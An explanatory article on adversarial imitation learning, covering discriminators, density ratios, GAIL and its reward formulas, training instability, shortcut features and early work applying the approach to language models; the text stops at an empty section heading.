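# Pairing a learned policy with a discriminator that compares its behaviour with a reference distribution

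## What are the policy, the discriminator and the reference distribution?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Driving was an early application. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces it back to ALVINN, a neural network that turned raw camera images into steering commands.

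Some later designs use two models instead of one. The first, the policy, chooses actions. The second, the discriminator, estimates whether each sample of behaviour came from the policy or from a trusted source, such as recordings of skilled humans or a controller already in service. The idea comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce fake samples and another to spot them, and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used the same adversarial training for policies that act over many steps.

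### A car that copies careful drivers

Suppose a company has thousands of hours of recordings of careful drivers and wants a car that drives the way they do. The policy is the rule that determines how the car acts in each situation. A situation is everything the policy receives before it chooses an action, including camera images or a bird's-eye view of the road, the car's speed, and context such as the route. An action is what the policy sends to the car, such as a steering angle and a braking force. The policy usually gives probabilities rather than a single choice, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s.

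The drivers are the demonstrators, and the spread of behaviour they exhibit is the reference distribution. Nobody can write that distribution down. The company knows it only through samples, namely the recordings. In other projects the reference is a program that engineers can run, called a base policy: an existing controller, say, or a language model trained only to imitate text. A base policy supplies fresh samples on demand. (Papers in this field mostly write "state" for the situation, "expert" for the demonstrator, and "imitator" or "generator" for the policy.)

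Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use the recordings, needs no discriminator. It trains the policy to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a, so the policy is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to something a driver did. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method is effective for something so simple and needs no driving during training, but calls the resulting policies "very fragile".

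### How small copying errors grow

The cloned policy is fragile because the recordings contain only the situations that careful drivers got into. If the policy steers a few centimetres too far left, the next camera image is slightly unlike anything in the recordings, so the next steering command is likely to be slightly worse. Eventually the car ends up somewhere no careful driver ever was, and the policy's output there is close to arbitrary. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift, and the growth in mistakes that follows is called compounding error.

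*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a back-of-envelope calculation of the size of the effect. It assumes that the policy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers after its first error. The first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in a run of H steps it spoils the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over t gives an average of roughly εH²/2 spoiled steps when εH is small. At one error per 10,000 steps, a run of 100 steps loses about half a step on average, while a run ten times as long loses about 48 steps, nearly a hundred times as many.

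The general result, from earlier work that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on, is that a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. In some problems the growth is quadratic. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the actions the demonstrator would have taken in the situations the policy reaches, and adds them to the training data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that a demonstrator who took over after an error could recover within a few steps. DAgger beat previous approaches at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, but it needs a demonstrator who stays available throughout training.

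The quadratic figure is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that it arose partly because the older analysis counted disagreements. With the logarithmic loss described above, a deterministic demonstrator and one rule that applies at every step, the gap to the demonstrator grows linearly with the length of the run. It does not grow at all if the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range however long the run is. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap. The theory assumes that the family of policies under training contains the demonstrator's own. For demonstrators who vary their choices, as human drivers surely do, the quadratic worst case returns unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

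The problem is worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems that look easy: disturbances die out exponentially fast on their own, and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. They prove that any smooth, deterministic policy that learns from the demonstrations alone can still have an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor exponential in the length of the run. In their simulation of one such system, every learned policy eventually strayed further than a controller that did nothing. These results are consistent with the reassuring bounds of Foster and colleagues, because those bounds depend on reproducing the demonstrator's exact choice with high probability, which is feasible for a word or a chess move but not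 for a real number.

Simchowitz and colleagues find that sufficiently varied demonstrations help with this, as do more complicated policies, including ones that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking"). For chunks of k actions, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the worst-case growth at about (k + 1)^(H/k), provided the policy fits the demonstrator well over the whole chunk. Over 100 steps, this is around 10^30 with single actions and around 3 × 10^10 with chunks of ten, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. Oddly, a policy that acts on an observation from several steps ago gets the same reduction.

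These worst cases explain why a good score on recorded data is weak evidence of driving ability, though they don't predict how a particular car will behave. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, treats low error on held-out recordings as necessary but insufficient evidence of that ability, and examines how the policy performs when it drives.

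### Comparing where a policy goes

Behaviour cloning compares actions, and only in situations the demonstrators reached. To catch drift, one has to compare the situations too. The usual tool is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

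μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(situation s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, step 100 counts for about 37% as much as step 0. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to one, so that μ is a proper probability distribution. Ho and Ermon leave that factor out, which changes the scale and nothing else.

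A policy can closely match the drivers' action probabilities in the recorded situations and still have an occupancy measure far from theirs. For example, tiny steering errors could put it on the hard shoulder for a tenth of the journey, while careful drivers are hardly ever there.

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a result that Ho and Ermon take from earlier work. A policy that reproduced the drivers' occupancy measure perfectly would therefore be the drivers' policy, and perfect cloning would produce the same policy. The methods differ when imitation is imperfect. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) explains that cloning matches the actions given the situation, while adversarial imitation (training a policy until a discriminator cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's) also explicitly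 matches the situations visited.

The company can't compute the occupancy measure of its human drivers because it has only samples of their driving. A discriminator needs only those samples and samples from the policy's own runs.

### What an ideal discriminator learns

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour x came from the reference distribution. The behaviour x could be a situation and an action, or just an action if the situation is fixed.

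Give the discriminator N samples from each source. A particular x turns up about N × p_ref(x) times among the reference samples and about N × p_policy(x) times among the policy's. Training scores the discriminator by log D for every reference sample and by log(1 − D) for every policy sample, so the contribution of x, divided by N, is

p_ref log D + p_policy log(1 − D).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to D is zero, which means p_ref / D = p_policy / (1 − D). Rearranging gives

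D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_policy).

This is the first proposition in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. It means that D is the share of x's appearances in the pooled samples that came from the reference. If the policy and reference match exactly, D is 1/2 everywhere.

The odds are even simpler. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p_ref / p_policy, the density ratio, and taking the logarithm gives

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_ref / p_policy).

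A classifier that only sorts samples into two classes estimates how much more likely each behaviour is under one distribution than under the other, without estimating either distribution separately. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that estimating this ratio is easier than estimating the two densities, because they determine the ratio but cannot be recovered from it.

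The equal numbers of policy and reference samples matter because unequal numbers shift the log-odds by a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of sample counts. Ten policy samples for every reference sample would lower every log-odds by about 2.3, so a behaviour with D = 0.64 under equal numbers would get 0.15. The ranking of behaviours stays the same, but a fixed cut-off no longer has the same meaning.

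In practice, the discriminator is a neural network trained on a finite set of samples, so it only approximates the formula. Goodfellow and colleagues also note in their proof that the formula doesn't define a value for behaviour that neither source ever produces. The network still outputs a number for such behaviour, but no sample has constrained that number.

Papers differ on whether D is high for the reference or for the policy's behaviour, so readers should check which convention each one uses. Goodfellow and colleagues, Burnwal and colleagues, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) all make D high for the reference. Ho and Ermon make D high for the policy's behaviour and train the policy to minimise log D. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) follows the same convention as Ho and Ermon,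 and the network that Laidlaw and colleagues train outputs log(p_policy / p_ref), which is the log-odds with a minus sign. Ghasemipour and colleagues restate Ho and Ermon's algorithm with the sign reversed. Anyone who combines a reward formula from one paper with a discriminator from another may train the policy away from the reference.

### One situation, three actions

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, and the car can slow down (A), hold its speed (B) or speed up (C). The careful drivers choose these actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. A half-trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

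| Action | Reference | Policy | D | Log-odds | Term in KL | Term in chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow down | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| B, hold speed | 0.099 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1.11 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| C, speed up | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.005 | −5.30 | 1.06 | 39.80 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 1.10 | 40.2 |

The policy speeds up 200 times as often as the drivers do, so when the car speeds up, an ideal discriminator outputs a probability close to 1 that the policy is driving.

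The last two columns turn the comparison into a single distance. KL divergence from policy to reference is the average of log(p_policy / p_ref) over the policy's own actions. Here it is about 1.10 nats, using natural logarithms. Chi-squared divergence is the average of p_policy / p_ref − 1, also over the policy's actions, and is about 40.2, nearly all of it from C. It is so much larger because KL takes the logarithm of the ratio before averaging and chi-squared does not. As Laidlaw and colleagues put it, the KL penalty therefore rises linearly with the log-ratio and the chi-squared penalty exponentially.

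If the policy's probability of C drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and the difference goes to A, the KL divergence falls from 1.10 to about 0.20, and the chi-squared divergence falls from 40.2 to about 0.8. A designer who mainly fears rare, extreme departures from the reference therefore has reason to prefer chi-squared, though it is also hard to estimate from samples because one rare action can dominate it.

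KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Behaviour cloning minimises it in the other direction, from reference to policy, which averages over what the drivers do. In the original example, this divergence is about 0.41 nats, and the term for speeding up (C) is about −0.005 because the drivers almost never do it. Cloning still discourages C, but only indirectly, because any probability the policy assigns to C reduces the total left for A and B.

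### Three uses for the judgement

Engineers can use the discriminator's output in three ways. It can be the training reward, as in Ho and Ermon's method. If the reward is the log-odds, the policy receives 0.59 for slowing down at the crossing and −5.30 for speeding up. The output can also be a penalty on a policy that pursues some other reward, such as a short journey time, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' work. The policy then loses part of that reward as its behaviour becomes unlikely under the reference. Finally, the output can be a filter that checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. A cut-off at D = 0.1 would allow A and B and block C.

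The reward and the penalty change the policy, which changes p_policy and therefore the ideal D, so training usually alternates between updating the policy and updating the discriminator. A filter, by contrast, can be applied to a policy that engineers no longer train.

### Usual is not the same as good

Discriminators are easily confused with reward models and harm classifiers, which also score behaviour but learn from human judgements. A reward model, common in chatbot training, learns to predict which of two outputs people prefer, or what scores they give. A harm classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A discriminator's labels, which take almost no effort to produce, record only whether each sample came from the policy or the reference distribution. D therefore measures how usual a behaviour is in the reference compared with the policy, not whether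 the behaviour is good.

If the company's careful drivers habitually go slightly over the speed limit, the reference will include that habit, and a policy that keeps strictly to the limit will look different from the drivers. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that imitation mainly aims to replicate the demonstrator, not to find better strategies, and that flawed demonstrators can pass on their errors, particularly in edge cases. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) similarly notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can give degraded performance. The recordings can also lack good behaviour. Mounting the verge to avoid a child may be exactly right yet appear in almost none of them, and a policy that does it more readily than the drivers did will get a low D for it.

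The score also depends on the policy, whereas a harm label does not. Suppose training succeeds, and the car now speeds up towards a waiting pedestrian one time in a thousand, as the drivers did. The ideal D for speeding up is then 1/2, the same as for slowing down, even though a sound harm classifier would flag speeding up every time.

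## How does a discriminator train a policy to imitate demonstrations?

Ho and Ermon designed their method for engineers who have recordings of a demonstrator but can't ask for more and have no reward function for the task. Apart from cloning, the usual approach was inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a given reward, and the inverse problem is to find a reward for which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best choice. Many older algorithms started with a candidate reward, trained a policy on it to completion, compared the policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's and adjusted the reward, so every adjustment required a full run of reinforcement learning.

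Ho and Ermon proved that the procedure amounts to choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. The penalty that the designer places on candidate reward functions determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the match must be exact, which is impractical with a finite set of recordings because the policy would have to avoid nearly everything the recordings lack. If the designer allows only rewards built from a few hand-picked features, the method scales to large problems but may fail to imitate the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon found a penalty that lets an ordinary two-class classifier estimate closeness, and named the resulting method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

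### The objective and the training loop

With D high for the reference, the objective is

min over π, max over D: E_ref[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

E_ref averages over the demonstrator's behaviour and E_policy over the policy's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a|s), and λ sets its weight. Entropy is larger for more random policies. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives the first two terms in this form.

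With an ideal discriminator, the first two terms sum to 2 × JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from the policy and from the reference to an equal mixture of the two. Their sum is about −1.14 for the half-trained car at the crossing. It would fall to its minimum, −1.39, if the policy matched the drivers.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches and the actions it takes.
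2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these samples from the demonstrator's.
3. Give each of the policy's samples a reward of −log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, raising the probability of actions that lead to more total reward.

The last step needs reinforcement learning because the discriminator's gradient can't pass through the road, the tyres and the other drivers to reach the policy. *ADP* (2026) applies a similar loop to walking humanoid robots. Its policy also receives only a reward, and the discriminator's loss doesn't pass back through the simulator.

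Updates to the policy and the discriminator must alternate. At the crossing, the reward is 1.03 for slowing down, 0.29 for holding speed and 0.005 for speeding up. If these rewards stayed fixed, the best policy would slow down every time, although the drivers do so only nine times in ten. The discriminator has to be trained on the overcautious policy's behaviour before it can lower the reward for slowing down and raise the one for holding speed. Ho and Ermon therefore used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, as measured by KL divergence.

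### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid body with 17 action dimensions. The demonstrations came from policies they had already trained on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 situation-action pairs. The table gives average scores for six of the tasks, with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. Higher scores are better.

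| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, most | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 to 25 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 to 25 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 to 25 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 to 25 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 to 240 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
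| Reacher | 4 to 18 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over behavioural cloning is largest when there are few demonstrations. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, GAIL matched the demonstrator with four demonstrations, or about 200 state-action pairs, while cloning learned very little. Cloning did better on Reacher, where an arm must move to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL's average score on Reacher was below the −43.2 of a random policy, though scores varied greatly between runs. Adding a small entropy bonus raised the average to −32.4.

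Some of the cloning figures look erratic. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. For the larger walking tasks, these averages come from repeated runs of a single trained policy, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. In the conference version, Ho and Ermon repeated the training five to seven times on every task except Humanoid, and GAIL's results varied little.

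Cloning did much better in a later comparison in *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), which used a different implementation. It slightly outscored ordinary GAIL on four of five tasks, and matched or exceeded the demonstrator's average on those four. GAIL led only on Ant, by 2,087 to 1,937. The original margins between the two methods seem to depend a good deal on the data and the set-up.

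### Why practice limits compounding errors

A car trained by behavioural cloning starts to drift only once it is in use. With GAIL, it drifts towards the kerb during training, so the discriminator can learn that the policy is there much more often than the drivers are. Reinforcement learning then credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the policy becomes less likely to make the small steering error that began the drift and more likely to steer steadily. It also learns to recover, because steering back towards the middle of the lane leads to better rewards later. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) similarly attributes the benefit to training the reward and the policy together, so that the policy's results adjust the reward.

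More recordings don't necessarily make a cloned policy play better. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) studied a robotic version of Klask, a two-player table game in which magnets under the board move pegs that strike a ball. They increased the data for cloning from 80,000 steps to 5 million. The policy predicted the demonstrator's actions better, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but its results in play stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the demonstrator's. In a policy they cloned from human play, the pegs drifted to the edges of the board, where human players rarely put them. Sohm and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with compounding error, although they did not isolate the opponent's contribution.

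Training a policy this way takes a lot of practice. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the Hopper policy trained on 25 million steps of its own behaviour, and the Humanoid policy on 75 million. At ten decisions a second, 25 million steps would be about 29 days of continuous driving. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL needed about as much practice as it took to train the demonstrators on the true reward, and suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount.

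Practice also can't fully replace demonstrations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that with K practice runs and N demonstrations, the remaining imitation gap is at most proportional to 1/K + 1/N. Their result covers runs of limited length and an objective that regularises both the reward and the policy, with fixed settings. With 100 demonstrations, going from 10,000 practice runs to a million lowers 1/K + 1/N by only about 1%.

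Training with GAIL can also be dangerous, because the policy tries random actions to find which ones bring its behaviour closer to the demonstrator's. DAgger can instead get the correct actions by querying the demonstrator. A car trained with GAIL on public roads would have to drive badly, and might hit people, before the discriminator's reward could correct it. Engineers therefore train mostly in simulators, though these may not resemble real roads.

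### The formula that turns D into a reward

Ho and Ermon's −log(1 − D) is one of several ways to turn a discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) calls this step reward assignment and compares four existing formulas with a new one. In the table below, ℓ is the log-odds, and the numbers come from the crossing example. The last column gives the reward when the policy matches the drivers and D is 1/2.

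| Method | Reward | Slow down | Hold speed | Speed up | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 1.03 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| AIRL | ℓ | 0.59 | −1.11 | −5.30 | 0 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D | −0.44 | −1.39 | −5.30 | −0.69 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ × e^ℓ | −1.06 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |
| DAIL | 0.5 × D × (1 + tanh ℓ) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

GAIL, AIRL and GAIL-heuristic rank the three actions identically, but the sign of the reward matters when the policy can affect how long a run lasts. Suppose the reward is log D and the car already drives exactly like the drivers. Each step then has a reward of −0.69, and with a discount factor of 0.99 an endless drive adds up to about −69. If a crash ends the run and nothing after it counts, the car gets a higher total by leaving the road immediately, for a single reward of perhaps −5.3.

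An always-positive reward has the opposite fault of encouraging the policy to prolong a run. Under GAIL's formula, a perfect ten-step drive to the destination earns about 6.6 in total. Circling the block forever, with log-odds of −2 at every step, earns 0.13 a step and 12.7 in total. The discriminator will lower that reward as the car circles more, but it can never make it negative. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, a fall ends the run, so a positive reward favours staying upright regardless of what the demonstrations contain. This bias may account for some of GAIL's lead over cloning.

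AIRL's log-odds can be positive or negative, but their average over the policy's own behaviour is minus the KL divergence from policy to reference. This average is −1.10 at the crossing and stays below zero until the policy matches the reference. Chirra and colleagues think the negative average is probably why AIRL did badly on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games in which a policy can end a run early. GAIL-heuristic also did badly there.

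One remedy is to treat the end of a run as a permanent situation that the discriminator also scores. Another is to make every run the same length. Chirra and colleagues did this for their simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps, but not for the arcade games, where it made performance much worse.

FAIRL's row is correct, even though the formula penalises slowing down, which the drivers do most. FAIRL gives its largest reward for behaviour that the policy produces somewhat more often than the demonstrator does. In theory, the policy will spread beyond the reference distribution and then narrow to match it. In the tests by Chirra and colleagues, FAIRL did poorly on both the robots and the games, probably because its penalties grow exponentially.

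### A formula found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues found the last formula in the table, DAIL, by automated search. They began with the four existing formulas, written as code, and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new candidates. For each candidate, they trained a policy on the MinAtar version of Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the demonstrations. They then used the best candidates to produce the next generation. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours.

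In the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the four existing formulas, and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also beat all four on the other two arcade games. On five simulated robot tasks, DAIL had the highest mean score, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. These comparisons used ten demonstrations per task, with only every twentieth step kept, and 16 training runs.

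The likely explanation is how much reward each formula gives at low log-odds. During training, most of the policy's behaviour had log-odds between −1 and 0, and values near −2 indicated nearly random play. At −2, GAIL's formula gives 18% of the reward it gives for a perfect match, while DAIL's gives less than 1%. Chirra and colleagues checked this explanation by testing the two factors of DAIL's formula separately. D alone, which falls off most gently, did worst, and the whole formula did best.

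DAIL's advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised, meaning how its training discourages extreme or overly complicated judgements. DAIL beat GAIL under three of five schemes. It scored 0.80 against GAIL's 0.85 with no regularisation, and 0.61 against 0.73 with an entropy bonus. DAIL's formula also has no theoretical guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to any standard divergence. However, a second search on the same game produced very similar formulas, and DAIL itself ranked in the top five of a search on Breakout, so its discovery is less likely to have been luck.

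### Why training is unstable

Even with a good formula for converting the discriminator's score into a reward, the score itself keeps changing. As the policy improves against the latest discriminator, the discriminator changes in turn, and behaviour that used to earn a high reward may stop doing so. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator's correction is valid only near the policy that produced its samples. In practice, scores can fluctuate throughout training, sometimes even after the policy has matched the demonstrator.

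Luo and colleagues modelled the policy and the discriminator as a system of differential equations and examined the point where training should end, where the policy matches the demonstrator's and D equals 1/2 everywhere. They proved that GAIL with an entropy bonus can't settle there. The discriminator rewards all behaviour equally at that point, so only the entropy bonus still affects the policy, pushing it towards more random actions than the demonstrator's. Setting the bonus's weight, λ, to zero makes the point an equilibrium again. This result can't fully explain GAIL's instability, because Ho and Ermon had set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, and a system with an equilibrium can still circle around it without converging.

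*C-GAIL* addresses this problem using control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a target. It subtracts (k/2)(D − 1/2)² from the discriminator's objective, where k is a constant, to pull D towards 1/2. Adding this term to a more data-efficient variant of GAIL, with four demonstrations per task, made training about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and reduced the swings on Ant about tenfold. By the end of training, the situations visited were more than twice as close to the demonstrator's as without the term on all five tasks. The proof of stability covers a simplified one-step problem and requires a second correction, to the policy, that depends on the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. These are unknown, so the practical version omits this correction and has no stability guarantee.

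Other remedies also constrain the discriminator. *ADP* trains it to output +1 for the reference and −1 for the policy, penalising the squared error. Ignoring regularisation, the ideal output is 2D − 1, which is −0.99 for speeding up at the crossing and cannot go below −1, whereas the log-odds have no lower limit. *ADP* also uses a gradient penalty, which discourages the output from changing sharply around the reference samples, so that behaviour close to a sample scores only slightly worse than an exact match.

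For legged robots, *PDM* (2026) examines the samples that the discriminator trains on. A discriminator that separates the policy's samples from the reference samples too early and too confidently scores nearly all of the policy's attempts equally badly, which gives the policy little to learn from. Some randomness in the policy's actions prevents this overfitting, but too much makes the reward less informative. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) keeps adversarial training short. The policy first learns from recorded state transitions by another method, then trains with a discriminator for ten rounds at a much lower learning rate. The adversarial stage raises the score only slightly but makes the results more consistent.

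Diwan and colleagues change the reward itself. Their method, TRIRL, keeps a running reward r, which at each round moves part of the way towards the latest estimate of the log density ratio:

new r = (1 − ε) × r + ε × β × log(p_ref / p_policy).

Here ε is the step size and β is the weight on matching the demonstrator. The algorithm then improves the policy on the new reward, keeping it within a set KL divergence of the previous policy. This limit usually prevents it from reaching the best policy for that reward. Diwan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still exactly optimal, counting an entropy bonus, for the reward produced by a smaller step of ε / (1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit constrained the policy. With ε = 0.5 and η = 4, the smaller step is 0.1. The algorithm keeps the reward from this smaller step, so the policy is always optimal for the current reward,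 and in theory every round brings the policy closer to the demonstrator.

Diwan and colleagues report that TRIRL's aggregate score, over 20 repetitions per task, was 2.4 times that of the best existing methods. In their comparison of reusable rewards, though, AIRL scored 0.68 on Hopper during training and TRIRL scored 0.49. The difference was larger, and in TRIRL's favour, when a new policy had to learn from the finished reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy scored 0.63 with TRIRL's reward and 0.10 with AIRL's. A plain GAIL discriminator would be poorly suited to training a new policy, because after successful training its output is close to 1/2 for everything the original policy does.

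Diwan and colleagues call TRIRL non-adversarial, but it still has to learn the density ratio from samples in every round. The guarantee assumes that the learned ratio is correct.

### Shortcut features

A discriminator can also go wrong by learning an irrelevant difference. Suppose the drivers' recordings round steering angles to a tenth of a degree, while the policy outputs them to eight decimal places. The discriminator could identify almost every sample from the rounding, and its reward would contain little information about how well the car drives. The objective does not favour the differences that matter to engineers. *TAD* (2026), a study of training robot policies from a teacher's recorded runs, notes in its discussion of earlier work that the gap between a learned proxy and the real aim matters most when discriminator accuracy and task success diverge.

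When Sohm and colleagues used GAIL to train a policy for their Klask robot in simulation, the discriminator's metrics were nearly ideal in theory, but the policy played poorly. The discriminator's accuracy stayed at 55 to 60% and its loss at about 0.68, close to the 50% and 0.69 that guessing gives, as should happen when a policy imitates well. But the policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board and put its peg into its own goal in about 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. It still outscored the cloned policy when they played each other, by about 1.36 goals to 1.

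The accuracy figure was a poor measure of imitation partly because the researchers froze the discriminator whenever it correctly identified more than 75% of the policy's samples. Precautions like this against an overly strong discriminator are common, but they make low accuracy poor evidence of successful imitation.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took recorded moments of the demonstrator's play and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0, so the discriminator had learned a sensible feature of good play. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. Over the entire range, the log-odds moved only between 0.00 and 0.09, and D between 0.50 and 0.52. At the crossing, by comparison, the log-odds of slowing down and speeding up differ by 5.9.

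Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that this weak signal caused the poor play, because their set-up had another flaw. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. They suspect the discriminator may have distinguished the policy from the demonstrator by the size of the action alone, though they did not test this.

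The suspicion is hard to reconcile with the discriminator's reported accuracy of 55 to 60%. A simple rule that labelled every command above 0.2 as the policy's would have been right almost every time. Perhaps the freezing kept the discriminator from fully exploiting the difference, or perhaps it missed an obvious cue. Either way, its accuracy was near 50% even though anyone could have told the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's by looking at the commands.

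Designers can remove some shortcuts by controlling what the discriminator receives. Gavenski and colleagues give it the changes between successive situations instead of the situations, so that it can't memorise the ones recorded from the teacher. The discriminator in *ADP* receives a window of several steps. Sohm and colleagues, whose discriminator for Klask received only one moment at a time, propose a similar change. Giving the policy and the demonstrator the same speed limit was enough to fix the mismatch in commands, without a new architecture.

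## Does adversarial imitation work for language models?

Adversarial imitation works for language models, at least for the fairly small ones researchers have tried it on. It beats plain fine-tuning by a wide margin on some reasoning tasks and by a point or two on general chat. It is less clear what the discriminator rewards.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) describe writing as a series of decisions. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A set of expert answers represents the reference distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning is behaviour cloning because it trains the model to predict each token of an expert's answer from the text before it.

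Cloning has the same weakness here as in driving. During training the model only continues an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Practising is much easier than in driving, though. The next situation is always the old text with one token added, so no simulator is needed, and nobody gets hurt when the policy writes something bad. Engineers still need a way to score the answers the policy writes while practising. A discriminator can provide one, usually as a single score for the whole answer.

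### Two divergences, two training methods

Sun and van der Schaar derive both fine-tuning and adversarial training from the aim of bringing the policy's answers close to the expert's. The methods differ in the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning, like other behaviour cloning, minimises the divergence from reference to policy. The expert's probabilities don't depend on the policy, so this is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's answers. Adversarial training can minimise the divergence from policy to reference, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers y to a prompt x. Nobody can compute p_ref for a human expert, but the discriminator's log-odds estimate log(p_ref / π) and can serve as the reward.

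Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that real models and datasets rarely allow perfect imitation, and cloning and adversarial training then fail differently. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a toy problem in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The reference distribution has several peaks spread over ten possible outputs, but the policy can only form a single bell curve. Cloning stretches the curve over the whole range, while adversarial training settles on a region that the policy can match.

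Xiao and colleagues argue that the second behaviour suits alignment, since a model needs to produce good answers but not every kind of answer in the data. This seems right for a maths problem. It also means a successful policy may cover only part of the reference distribution.

### RARO: learning to reason from bare answers

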